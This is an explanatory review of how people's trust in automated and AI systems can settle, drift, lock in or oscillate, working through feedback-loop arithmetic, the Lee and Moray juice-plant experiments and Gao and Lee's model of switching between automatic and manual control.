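# Oscillating trust and unstable feedback between people and AI systems

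## What a trust feedback loop is and what makes it unstable

In a trust feedback loop, a person's trust in an automated system influences how much work they give it and how closely they check the results. Those choices determine which successes and failures the person sees, which in turn raise or lower their trust. Psychologists and engineers have studied this loop since the early 1990s, first with operators of simulated industrial plants and more recently with users of chatbots and coding agents (AI programs that write and run software for a user).

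Some feedback loops never settle. In a trust loop like this, a person would swing between relying on a system too much and relying on it too little, both of which cause problems. But people might equally settle at a steady level of reliance, drift over many months, or get stuck at one extreme. Telling these patterns apart takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### Trust and reliance

Most of the vocabulary dates from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which brought together research on trust between people and trust in machines. It treats trust as an attitude, namely someone's expectation that another person or a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, so a pilot who leaves the autopilot engaged relies on it regardless of how the pilot feels about it.

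Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Someone who expects a tool to be right nine times in ten has well-calibrated trust if it is right that often. Lee and See added the notion of temporal specificity, which is how closely a person's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability, and it matters a good deal for loops.

Overreliance means relying on a system where it is wrong or does worse than the alternative. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Underreliance means refusing or overriding a system where it is right or would do better. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automatic controllers and put the controllers' benefits at risk. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in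 *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior, such as a programmer accepting generated code with a security hole, so a survey of feelings does not measure it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) applies the definitions case by case. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, rejecting a right one is underreliance, and appropriate reliance requires that the person can tell the two apart. By this test, someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time overrelies in five cases out of a hundred, yet may still have chosen the best policy available if checking takes a lot of work. Raees and Papangelis would say that such a person merely complies. Lee and See were more lenient, allowing that it can make sense to rely on imperfect automation and accept some bad outcomes. The case-by-case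 test is the better measure of discernment, but a feedback loop depends on a person's general policy on delegating and checking, which is why the definitions above include the comparison with the alternative.

Trust and reliance usually go together, though *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) notes that the strength of the link varies widely. Lee and See explain why with a chain in which beliefs lead to trust, trust to an intention, and the intention to an act. Other factors can affect the steps in this chain. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also matter, and people who trust their own skill more than the machine tend to take over by hand.

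Studies that measure both trust and reliance show that the two can differ. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) compared automated driving at several levels of accuracy, with participants who began with either overtrust or undertrust. Their trust ratings followed the car's accuracy, but how often they agreed with its decisions depended on their initial overtrust or undertrust, with no significant main effect of accuracy. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), people who supervised a robot rated both their trust and their reliance. Reliance rose with trust roughly along a straight line that started well above zero, which suggests that people who do not trust a robot may still rely on it. Answers also scattered more widely at low trust.

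Among software developers, trust in AI tools and use of them have moved in opposite directions. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which describes a survey of more than 49,000 developers, reports that 80% used AI tools and that this share was rising, while trust in the tools' accuracy had fallen from 40% to 29%. A developer can doubt a tool and still use it daily, for instance because it saves time even after corrections. If a change in trust alters neither what people delegate nor how they check it, it can't affect what they see next, so the feedback loop is open even if their trust ratings go up and down.

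### How the loop closes

Lee and See described two ways in which trust can feed on itself. People seldom use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their distrust tends to last. People monitor a highly trusted system less often, and their trust can keep growing even though faults occasionally occur. The strength of the effect depends on the kind of system. A person can ignore the advice of a tool that highlights possible targets on a screen and still see what it highlights, but can observe how well automation runs a pump only while it is switched on.

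Both mechanisms push trust further in the direction it has already taken, which engineers call positive feedback. By itself, positive feedback drives trust to an extreme rather than making it oscillate. Oscillation requires negative feedback, some process by which high trust eventually produces evidence that lowers it. For example, a person who trusts an agent might give it harder jobs, see it fail more of them, and then trust it less.

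Checking AI output less eventually lowers trust if the errors that slip through later cause visible failures, but keeps trust high if nobody ever finds them. The social setting can also affect which happens. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) adds to ordinary learning from outcomes a reinforcing loop in which seeing colleagues use AI without checking it makes a person check less.

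(The words "positive" and "negative" have another use in this literature. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) recounts earlier work by Manzey and colleagues in which a success sets off a "positive loop" and a failure a "negative loop". Those are two kinds of experience. Positive and negative feedback in the engineer's sense concern whether the whole circuit amplifies a change in trust or opposes it, and either kind of circuit contains both successes and failures.)

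### Five patterns that look alike

Suppose a developer rates her trust in a coding agent every Friday for six months. If her ratings change over that time, at least five different processes could explain the changes.

Her trust may simply be settling. She began with a guess, learned from the agent's record, and levelled off near the agent's true reliability, perhaps after overshooting once, which is not enough to make a cycle.

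It may be a forced swing. The vendor shipped a bad update in March and repaired it in April, and her ratings fell and rose with the quality of the product. Her judgement is not at fault, and any fix has to come from the vendor.

In a self-sustained cycle, a user's trust in an agent rises and falls even though the agent's ability doesn't change. When her trust is high, she gives the agent harder jobs and skims the results. The errors surface two weeks later, and she responds by giving it only small tasks that she watches closely. Those go so well that her trust rises, and she starts handing over hard jobs again.

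Slow drift moves in one direction and does not reverse within the record. For example, her trust might grow a little with each uneventful week, or her ability to judge code might fade. When the record is short, drift is easy to mistake for part of a cycle.

Finally, lock-in appears as a flat line. Either she stopped using the agent after a bad week in February, or at some point she began accepting everything without reading it. In both cases, she no longer sees the evidence that might change her mind.

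Physicists have long distinguished forced swings from self-sustained cycles. Jenkins (2011), in *Self-oscillation*, defines self-oscillation as a periodic motion kept up by a power source that has no matching rhythm of its own; the motion itself controls when the power acts. According to Jenkins, the Tacoma Narrows bridge collapsed in 1940 because its twisting fed back on the vortices in the wind flowing past it. Introductory textbooks often attribute the collapse to forced resonance instead, as if the wind had pushed in time with the bridge. To tell the two kinds of motion apart, one needs more than film of a swaying bridge or a chart of trust ratings. One has to know what drove the motion, which for trust means knowing whether the system's capability changed.

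A chart can also mislead when the survey's answer options change. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of developers have some trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before. But the 87% combines four answers, by far the most popular being that they trust the output when they can easily verify it (48%). Only 6.6% trust AI for many tasks including important work decisions. The previous year's fall has a similar but smaller problem. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) acknowledges, in discussing students' answers, that the 2025 questionnaire introduced a neutral option that redistributed responses. Trust may well have changed, but the fall to 29% and the rise to 87% don't establish one turn of a cycle. The same retrospective shows the use of AI tools rising throughout, from 44% in 2023 to 62% and then 79%.

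### Gain, delay, inertia, hysteresis and bistability

Gain is how strongly one quantity responds to a change in another. A shower tap has high gain if a small turn takes the water from cold to scalding. In a trust loop, several gains multiply together: how far a failure lowers trust, how far lower trust changes what the person delegates and checks, and how far that changes the failures they see. If any of these is zero, the gain of the whole loop is zero. Gain can also differ between increases and decreases in trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* draws on a line of experiments in which failures changed trust more than successes did.

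Delay is the time before a change takes effect on trust. The systems analyst Donella Meadows gives the standard household example in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to Intervene in a System*, a shower in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap. Meadows kept correcting for a temperature that was already out of date, so the shower went from hot to cold and back. Jenkins finds the same idea in an explanation of the human voice from 1830. Air flowing past the vocal cords pushes them back towards a resting position, but the push depends on where the cords were a moment earlier, and this slight lag keeps them vibrating. A hidden bug that surfaces weeks after a developer accepts the code would add the same sort of lag to a trust loop.

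Trust has inertia, meaning that present trust depends on past trust, so it changes gradually even in response to strong evidence. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues trace this idea to an equation that Lee and Moray fitted to trust ratings from operators of a simulated juice plant. In the equation, trust on one trial depends partly on trust on the previous trial.

Inertia is hard to measure. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked through grammar, travel-planning and image questions with an AI's help. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported, on a scale of 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the reported belief did not change. The average adjustment was about half as large as an ideal statistical learner would make (a slope of 0.494),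 but among the reports that did change it was close to full size (0.949). The overall average may therefore describe almost nobody well. An unchanged report is also ambiguous, because the person may have learned nothing or may have shifted slightly and rounded the shift away.

Hysteresis is a gap between the point where something switches off and the point where it switches on again. A thermostat set to 20 degrees may stop the heating at 21 and restart it only at 19. Similarly, a user might abandon a tool when its success rate drops below 70% and come back only once it exceeds 90%. At 80%, the user could be in either state, depending on what happened before. This is called bistability, which means that two states are stable under the same conditions. Lee and See suggested that trust may also be bistable, because this would help explain why people exposed to the same machine differ so much.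 Two operators may start with nearly equal trust, but one engages the automation, sees it work and comes to trust it more, while the other stays with manual control and trusts it less.

Hysteresis can contribute to a cycle as well as to lock-in. Jenkins describes a class of self-oscillators, including the heart, that work by switching suddenly at thresholds. But something must keep moving the system from one threshold to the other. A person who has completely stopped using a tool and hears nothing more about it never reaches the threshold for coming back.

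### A worked example

The following model is an illustration made up to show the arithmetic, and no experiment stands behind its numbers. Let x(n) be the deviation of trust from its resting value at step n, so that x = 0 means trust sits where it would settle. At each step the person moves a fraction g of the way from their present trust towards the performance they observe. Suppose that observed performance falls by k units for every unit by which trust was above its resting value d steps ago, because the person then handed over harder tasks and checked less. Putting the two together gives

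x(n+1) = (1 − g) x(n) − g k x(n − d).

Here g is the speed of updating, k is how strongly trust affects what the person sees, and d is the delay. With g = 0.5 and no delay, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.5 − 0.5k. The deviation dies away if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, which for positive k means k below 3. Trust returns smoothly if k is below 1, and if k is between 1 and 3 it overshoots in alternating directions, by less each time.

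The loop becomes less stable if the consequences arrive one step late. With k = 2, which was comfortably stable before, if trust starts one unit above its resting value after a step at rest, its deviation goes 1, 0.5, −0.75, −0.88, 0.31, 1.03, and keeps swinging without dying away or growing. To find the general boundary, we can look for a solution in which each step multiplies the deviation by a fixed number r. This gives r² − 0.5r + 0.5k = 0. Once k exceeds 0.125, the two solutions are complex numbers, which describe a swing whose size changes by a factor of √(0.5k) per step, so it shrinks only if k is below 2. At k = 2, the angle of rotation per step has a cosine of 0.25, so it is about 75.5 degrees, and a full swing takes 360/75.5, or about 4.8 steps. A second step of delay lowers the limit on k further.

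| Delay (steps) | Loop is stable for positive k below | Length of a full swing at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 2 | about 4.8 steps |
| 2 | about 1.56 | about 7.2 steps |

Engineers see the same effect in much simpler systems. The *Control Theory Tutorial* shows how a delay in the feedback destabilises a process that only accumulates its input.

Lee and See expected something like this for trust, writing that poor temporal specificity would act as a time delay and make reliance unstable. In the model, delay does destabilize the loop, especially when the person reacts strongly to the late evidence. But the model also suggests a distinction Lee and See did not draw, between getting evidence late and updating on it slowly. Slow updating makes the loop more stable. With a one-step delay, cutting the updating speed g from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the limit on k for a stable loop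 from 2 to 5. The drawback is that a person who updates slowly stays wrong for longer when the system really changes.

Above the limit, the equation predicts swings in trust that grow without end, which is impossible. Jenkins points out that a linear equation can show that a resting state is unstable, but the size and shape of a lasting cycle depend on nonlinear features of the system. For trust, the most obvious candidates are its minimum and maximum, since nobody can delegate less than nothing or more than everything.

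If k is negative, higher trust makes the system look better, as when errors go unnoticed because nobody checks for them. If k is below −1, the deviation grows in one direction instead of oscillating, whatever the delay, until it reaches the floor or the ceiling. The same equation therefore produces lock-in when the sign of k is reversed.

If k = 0, what the person sees does not depend on their trust. The equation becomes x(n+1) = (1 − g) x(n), and for any g between 0 and 1 the deviation shrinks steadily toward zero without crossing it. With g = 0.5, a deviation of 1 becomes 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The delay no longer appears in the equation and cannot destabilize the loop. The loop cannot oscillate by itself, so trust goes up and down only if something outside the loop moves it, such as a real change in the system or a lucky or unlucky run of results.

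In the data that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, participants learned after every trial whether the AI had been right, even if they had not used its answer. This is a sensible way to study how people learn, and it can measure how quickly trust changes after a success or a failure. But because this design holds k at or near zero, it could not have produced self-sustained cycles even if people are prone to them.

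For each case, from the operators of the juice plant to developers approving the actions of coding agents, we therefore need to ask which of the five patterns the evidence shows. Showing a self-sustained cycle takes fairly strong evidence. The system's capability has to stay constant, people's trust has to affect what they see of it, and the record has to be long enough for trust to reverse direction more than once.

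## The simulated juice plant: how operators' trust fell and recovered

Some of the earliest records of trust changing over time come from experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the psychologists Bonnie Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee had volunteers run the plant on a computer, made parts of it faulty, and asked the volunteers after each run how much they trusted it. The ratings fell and then rose again, so the experiments are an obvious place to look for a trust cycle.

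### Running the plant

Muir and Moray's version of the plant, used in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), pasteurised milk. Jieun Lee rebuilt it for a replication and described how it worked in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). A pump moved raw milk from a main vat to a heater. Milk that left the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius went to the output vat. Hotter milk burned and went to waste, and cooler milk returned to the main vat. The operator always set the heating by hand, but could either type in each target flow rate for the pump or let an automatic controller match the pump to the incoming milk. The aim was to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry.

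Muir and Moray trained six male engineering students on the plant and then gave them pumps with different flaws. A pump's output could match its target exactly, miss it by a constant amount, or miss it by a random amount. Its display could likewise be accurate, wrong by a constant amount, or wrong by a random amount, which made nine combinations. In the replication, the constant error was 10% and the random error had a standard deviation of 2%. After every run, operators marked their trust in the pump on a 100-millimetre line.

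The original students trusted an accurate pump most, one with a constant error less, and one with a random error least. The same order held for the displays. Trust also grew from run to run when the pump was accurate or its error was constant, but not when the error was random. People can apparently get used to a flaw they can predict, so that their trust settles in the sense described in the previous section.

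Lee and Moray's orange juice plant produced a longer record. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, each participant rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. Raeth and Reising (1998) give more detail in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapted the work to pilots and that Lee and Moray both reviewed. A fault made the plant deliver more or less than the operator had set, by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35%, with random variation. The trust model used six-minute intervals, so 60 trials come to about six hours of operation.

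### How trust fell and how far it came back

Trust fell when a fault appeared. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the doctoral thesis behind this work, John Lee (1992) reports that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials. According to Jieun Lee's summary of the 1992 results, trust during a continuous fault was lowest when the fault first appeared, then recovered while the plant was still faulty, but not to its earlier level.

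It may seem odd that people regain trust in a machine that is still broken. But Lee and Moray found that trust depended on how well the plant as a whole was performing as well as on the fault, and an operator who learns to work around a fault can get the output back up. Their equation separates the two influences. Using the coefficients that Raeth and Reising reproduce, and multiplying out the products, it reads

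trust(t) = 0.570 trust(t − 1) − 0.740 fault(t) + 0.296 fault(t − 1) + 0.062 performance(t) − 0.013 performance(t − 1).

t is the current trial and t − 1 is the one before. Performance is a percentage of the best the operator and plant could do together. Fault is a code from 1 to 4 for the size of the error, with 0 used here for a trial without an error. The full model also has a random term for whatever else affects a rating.

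The 0.570 is the inertia of trust, the share of any deviation from the resting level that carries over to the next trial. A new fault lowers the rating by 0.74 for each step of the code, so a 35% fault immediately lowers it by almost three points. Performance would have to drop by 48 percentage points to lower trust as much through lost output alone. Operators seem to have lost trust because of the fault itself, as well as its effect on production.

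The previous trial's fault has a plus sign because inertia alone would overstate how long a fault's effect lasts, not because past faults made people more trusting. Inertia would carry 0.422 of the original 0.74 drop in trust into the next trial. The correction subtracts 0.296 and leaves 0.126, so operators' trust recovered sharply as soon as a fault had cleared. The small negative term for past performance likewise corrects the effect of changes in output.

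Lee and Moray looked only one trial back because, as Moray later told Raeth and Reising, adding earlier trials did not improve the fit.

To see what the equation implies, suppose the plant has been running steadily at 80% of its best. A 35% fault then occurs for one trial and output drops to 60%, after which the plant works as before. These performance figures are invented for the example.

| Trial | Fault code | Performance (%) | Predicted trust |
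|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 80 | 9.1 |
| Fault | 4 | 60 | 4.9 |
| 1 after | 0 | 80 | 8.2 |
| 2 after | 0 | 80 | 8.6 |
| 3 after | 0 | 80 | 8.8 |
| 4 after | 0 | 80 | 8.9 |
| 5 after | 0 | 80 | 9.0 |

More than three-quarters of the lost trust returns in one trial. The rest returns more slowly, with each further trial closing 43% of the remaining gap. After five trials, or half an hour of plant time, trust has almost fully recovered. It never overshoots its old level.

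Suppose instead that the 35% fault begins and continues, and output falls to 50%, then climbs to 65% and back to 80% as the operator learns to cope. Predicted trust drops from 9.1 to 4.3 and then 4.0, rises to 4.6 and 4.8, and levels off just below 5. Jieun Lee describes this pattern of partial recovery during a continuing fault. All of the recovery comes from the performance terms, and the continuing fault keeps trust from recovering fully.

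Once a fault has gone, however, the equation always predicts a full recovery, because it has no term that would let one bad trial lower trust permanently. It also treats gains and losses in performance as having equal and opposite effects, although failures tend to move trust more than successes do. It breaks down near the top of the scale, where predicted trust would settle at 11.4 out of 10 if performance were 100% and there were no faults. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that nobody tested the assumption that trust is a linear sum of these quantities, and that the equation applies only where someone can measure faults and performance as Lee and Moray did.

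### Self-confidence as a rival to trust

An operator who loses trust in the automatic controller still has to decide whether to take over, and that depends on how good the alternative is. Lee and Moray's follow-up, published in 1994, therefore brought in self-confidence, meaning the operators' confidence in their own ability to run the plant by hand. Their equation for reliance, in the form that Raeth and Reising give, is roughly

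automatic(t) = φ automatic(t − 1) + A [trust(t) − self-confidence(t)] + B bias + noise,

where "automatic" is the share of the work that the operator gives to the controller.

The middle term, the difference between trust and self-confidence, matters most. If two operators both rate their trust at 7, but one has a self-confidence of 5 and the other of 9, this term shifts the prediction towards automatic control for the first and manual control for the second. The term with φ again represents inertia, here in behaviour, because people tend to keep using the mode they used last. The bias is a personal leaning for or against automation that stays the same from trial to trial.

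John Lee's thesis reports that a time-series model of trust and self-confidence, combined with individual biases, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results and showed that the biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation. This is a good fit for human behaviour, but part of it comes from the biases, so the percentages do not measure the effect of trust and self-confidence alone.

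Jieun Lee's later work on the milk plant gives weaker support. In one study, ten engineering students (after two others had failed to keep the plant running) rated their trust in the pump and their confidence in operating it under all nine combinations of flaws. They used the automatic pump 31% of the time when trust was higher than self-confidence, and 25% of the time when self-confidence was higher. The difference is in the direction Lee and Moray would expect, but it is small. The two ratings were also correlated, at 0.63 during training and 0.59 in the experiment itself. If experience with a plant raises both ratings, the difference between them may hardly change, and reliance may hardly change either.

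Operators were also slower to leave manual control than the equation would suggest. Lee and Moray report in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (1992) that operators switched to manual when a fault disabled automatic control, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance spoiled their own manual control. They kept going by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. If operators simply compared their trust with their self-confidence, they should have switched in both cases. Perhaps their self-confidence did not fall as far as it should have, or perhaps habit and bias outweighed the fall. Either way, they relied too little on the automation and a bad outcome did not correct this, which is closer to lock-in than to oscillation.

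Victor Riley, another reviewer of the Air Force report, expected that where automation mainly saves work pilots could do by hand, they would switch it off quickly when it fails and switch it back on more slowly when it recovers. The equation applies the same inertia to giving up automation and to taking it up again, so it would need something extra to produce true hysteresis.

### Forced swings

The plant data show real people's trust falling and recovering, sometimes more than once, but they are not evidence of a self-sustained cycle. Trust was responding to faults, and Lee and Moray chose the timing and size of those faults. If they had scheduled a brief fault every ten trials, a chart of the 60 ratings would have shown six dips at regular intervals set by their schedule.

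The fitted equation also could not produce a cycle by itself. If faults and performance hold steady, it behaves like the earlier worked example with k = 0 and an updating speed g of 0.43, so trust returns smoothly to its resting level.

Trust would cycle only if high trust eventually made the plant look worse. The experiments did link trust to operators' behavior. Muir and Moray found a strong positive correlation between trust in the automation and its use, and operators monitored it less when they trusted it more. John Lee's thesis likewise reports more frequent monitoring of untrusted automation. But using the automation more could not cause the faults, which were scheduled. The faults also affected how the equipment responded to a setting, so operators could still see them after taking over by hand. Switching between automatic and manual control therefore changed the evidence available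 to operators much less than it would for a developer who stops using a coding agent altogether.

Performance is the one place where the loop could have closed, since it depended partly on what operators did. The coefficients allow a rough check. Suppose that each extra point of trust lowered output on the next trial by c percentage points, perhaps because the operator left a poor controller running. Putting this into the equation and solving as before for the multiplier r gives

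r² − (0.57 − 0.062c) r − 0.013c = 0.

The loop stays stable until c reaches about 21, or about 17 with one more trial of delay. One additional point of trust on a ten-point scale would therefore have to reduce output by roughly a fifth of the plant's best before trust began to swing by itself. An effect that large is hard to believe for this plant. In Jieun Lee's two studies with the milk version, trust and score rose together, though weakly, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.36. This is most likely because good scores raised trust, but there is no sign that trust harmed scores.

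Raeth and Reising's adaptation illustrates the same point with a simulated attack mission. They added danger and a longer memory to the trust equation and ran it through a flight with seven faults. Predicted trust fell as low as 14% of its maximum for an inexperienced pilot and 19% for an experienced one, then climbed back above 90% in both cases once the faults stopped. Raeth and Reising chose the faults and the losses of performance as inputs, and wrote that a feedback loop would require performance to depend on how the pilot divided the work. A later model based on this type of plant goes further by treating the switch between automatic and manual control as part of the process.

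It is uncertain how far any of these numbers apply to other people. Muir and Moray's six students used the automatic pump only about 12% of the time. In Jieun Lee's first replication, with male students from several fields, the figure was 64%, and in the study with engineering students it was 27%. The replications also differed from Muir and Moray's study on which beliefs best predict overall trust, and FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the published attempt as failed. The basic finding that errors lower trust is not in dispute, but the replications found a clear drop in overall trust only for random errors in the display. Because reliance on nearly the same plant differed fivefold between groups, a coefficient such as 0.57 is best read as a description of Lee and Moray's volunteers.

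Those volunteers were novices running a plant that could not hurt anyone, for about six hours in total. Sixty trials would be enough to detect a fast cycle of five to seven trials, like the ones in the worked example, so the lack of any reported cycle is some evidence that none occurred. The experiment was too short to reveal a cycle that depends on mistakes being discovered weeks later.

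## A model of switching between automatic and manual control

Operators' trust in the juice plant fell and recovered because the experimenters switched faults on and off. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models operators of a similar plant. In this model, the choice between automatic and manual control determines what an operator can learn next, which closes the feedback loop that Lee and Moray's trust equation left open. The model also allows trust to rise and fall in a cycle when the machine never changes, although Gao and Lee did not report such a cycle.

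### From belief to a switch

The model grew out of decision field theory, which the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. In that theory, a person's attention moves between possible outcomes, and each moment of attention shifts a running preference towards one option. The person chooses when the preference crosses a threshold. In Gao and Lee's illustration, an operator who relies on automation loses 500 points if the automation has a fault and gains 500 if the fault affects manual control. An operator who uses manual control gains 200 in the first case and loses 200 in the second. An operator who spends more than half the time thinking about automation faults will come to prefer manual control.

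That theory covers a single decision. An operator makes many, and each one affects the evidence available for the next, so Gao and Lee linked the decisions through the operator's beliefs. Let C be the automation's true capability, a single number that combines how rarely it fails with how well it does the job otherwise, and let B(n) be what the operator believes C to be at step n. While the operator can see how the automation performs, belief moves towards the truth:

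B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b1) [C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)].

While the operator cannot see it, belief moves back towards what the operator thought at the start:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b0) [B(0) − B(n − 1)].

The parameter b1 describes how poorly the display conveys the automation's capability. At b1 = 1, one look fully corrects the operator's belief. At b1 = 100, each step corrects only 1% of the error, and Gao and Lee's simulated operators barely responded to gradual changes. The parameter b0 describes how long the operator keeps an updated belief once the evidence stops. At b0 = 1, the operator returns to the initial belief at once, and at a very large b0, the operator keeps the latest belief almost indefinitely.

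Trust T follows this belief. Self-confidence SC follows a matching belief, B′, about how well the operator can run the plant by hand:

T(n) = (1 − s) T(n − 1) + s B(n) + noise

SC(n) = (1 − s) SC(n − 1) + s B′(n) + noise.

Here s is the weight of the newest belief. At s = 1 trust has no inertia, and at s = 0 it never responds to evidence. The noise stands for everything besides perceived capability that affects trust, such as wandering attention. The operator's preference for automatic control is then

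P(n) = T(n) − SC(n).

An operator stays on automatic control until P falls below −θ, and on manual control until P rises above +θ. Between the two thresholds, operators keep using whichever mode they are already in, which is hysteresis as defined earlier. Gao and Lee would expect a larger θ when the decision is important, complex or risky, because people then deliberate longer before they switch.

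### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee compared the model with the behaviour of 24 people in an earlier study by See, Lee's co-author on *Trust in automation*. The participants ran a simulated juice plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days. Some heard a continuous sound that tracked the state of the plant, and the others heard meaningless noise. Each participant had ten trials with growing faults in automatic control and ten with growing faults in manual control. Half had the automatic faults first, so the two sounds and two fault orders made four conditions.

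The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much operators used automatic control. It also followed their average trust ratings, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. The correlations for self-confidence ranged more widely, from 0.47 to 0.86. Gao and Lee attribute the lowest correlation largely to one participant whose self-confidence collapsed when a fault began.

Operators almost always spent the whole four-minute trial in one mode, either automatic or manual, and the model can reproduce this because of its threshold θ. Gao and Lee showed how much each parameter mattered by changing one at a time in the condition where the sound was informative and manual faults came first.

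| Change to the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| None (s = 0.5, θ = 0.27, b1 = 2) | 79% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| High threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |
| No noise | 48% |
| Trust ignores new evidence (s = 0) | 38% |
| Trust has no inertia (s = 1) | 77% |
| Perfectly clear display (b1 = 1) | 80% |
| Very unclear display (b1 = 100) | 35% |

The threshold is essential, but the inertia of trust hardly matters, since removing it makes the model only two percentage points worse. Gao and Lee took s = 0.5 from Lee and Moray's work, where a similar share of trust carried over from one trial to the next, but these data do not require that value. This evidence suggests that operators persisted with one mode mainly because they were reluctant to switch, and much less because their trust changed slowly.

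Each simulated operator switches sharply between manual and automatic control, but the average across many operators is a smooth curve. A group can therefore show a smooth relation between trust and reliance even if each member's behaviour is all-or-nothing. When trust equals self-confidence, the curve that Gao and Lee fitted to their simulations gives a 61% chance of automatic control, which reflects a bias towards automation. The chance rises to 86% if trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.27 and drops to 28% if trust is lower by the same amount.

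### Automation that people can judge only by using it

Lee and See had noted that people can judge some automation only while it is running. Gao and Lee call such automation mode-dependent, and they call automation that people can observe at any time mode-independent. A photocopier's sorting function is mode-dependent, but radar is mode-independent because air traffic controllers can see how it is performing even when they don't accept its information. A coding agent is closer to the photocopier, since a developer who no longer uses it has little chance to see how it performs.

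The difference matters most after a repair. Suppose an operator with a manual capability of 0.6 has just switched from a failing controller to manual control. The operator's belief in the controller has dropped to 0.3 and trust to 0.32. Someone then repairs the controller so that it would perform at 0.9, the capability the operator first believed it had. Assume s = 0.5, θ = 0.27 and no noise.

If the operator can watch the idle controller on a clear display (b1 = 1), belief jumps to 0.9 and trust then rises. After five steps, trust passes 0.87, the point at which P exceeds 0.27. An operator who cannot watch the controller has to wait for the bad impression to fade. This takes seven steps if b0 is 2 and 150 steps if b0 is 50, a value that gave Gao and Lee a slightly better fit than very low or very high ones. If this operator initially believed the capability was only 0.8, trust will never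 rise above 0.8 and the operator will never return to automatic control.

Gao and Lee's own simulation, with noise and 28 trials, shows the same contrast. Reliance was identical for both kinds of automation until the faults ended, but then operators who could see the automation working returned to it much sooner. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why people in some studies resumed using repaired automation without delay, while trust in an automated pump did not recover fully. The explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways, and the pump is an imperfect example because operators could see some of its faults while controlling it manually.

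Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe the same loss of information in people and organisations generally and call it the hot stove effect. Someone who has one bad experience with an option avoids it, and so never finds out that the experience was unrepresentative. An apparent dislike of risk or change may be a by-product of learning only from what one tries. Even just trying an option less often after a bad impression leaves the final belief about it too low on average. A developer who gives an agent fewer jobs after a failure could therefore end up underestimating it, even if they never stop using it.

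Lost information is probably not the whole reason for slow recovery. In the choice experiment in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, an option became better or worse over time, and some participants saw the results of the options they had not chosen. Even these participants adapted less well to improvement, picking the better option in the second period 52% of the time after an improvement and 64% after a decline. Among participants who saw only the results of their own choices, the figures were 44% and 67%. The gap was therefore 12 percentage points with the extra information and 23 without it. These results suggest that letting people see how an unused system performs would help, but that they would still return to it less readily than they leave it.

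### A cycle of twelve steps

In the repair example, the times for the operator who could not watch the controller do not depend on the repair, because that operator sees nothing of the controller while it is idle. The operator would return to automatic control after seven steps even if the controller had not been repaired, then find that it was still bad, switch back to manual, and forget again how bad it was.

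The following calculation is derived from Gao and Lee's equations but does not appear in their paper. It uses s = 0.5, θ = 0.27, b1 = 1 and b0 = 2, with no noise. The operator's manual capability is 0.6, and the operator knows this, so self-confidence stays at 0.6. The automation's capability is always 0.3, but the operator initially believes it is 0.9 and can observe it only while using the automation. With self-confidence fixed, the operator switches to manual control when trust falls below 0.33 and back to automatic control when trust rises above 0.87.

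| Step | Control in use | Belief | Trust | What the operator does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | starts on automatic |
| 1 | automatic | 0.30 | 0.60 | stays |
| 2 | automatic | 0.30 | 0.45 | stays |
| 3 | automatic | 0.30 | 0.38 | stays |
| 4 | automatic | 0.30 | 0.34 | stays |
| 5 | automatic | 0.30 | 0.32 | switches to manual |
| 6 | manual | 0.60 | 0.46 | stays |
| 7 | manual | 0.75 | 0.60 | stays |
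| 8 | manual | 0.83 | 0.71 | stays |
| 9 | manual | 0.86 | 0.79 | stays |
| 10 | manual | 0.88 | 0.83 | stays |
| 11 | manual | 0.89 | 0.86 | stays |
| 12 | manual | 0.90 | 0.88 | switches to automatic |
| 13 | automatic | 0.30 | 0.59 | stays |
| 17 | automatic | 0.30 | 0.32 | switches to manual |

The operator uses the automation for five steps, then works by hand for seven, and repeats this self-sustained cycle for as long as the conditions hold. Trust swings between about 0.32 and 0.88.

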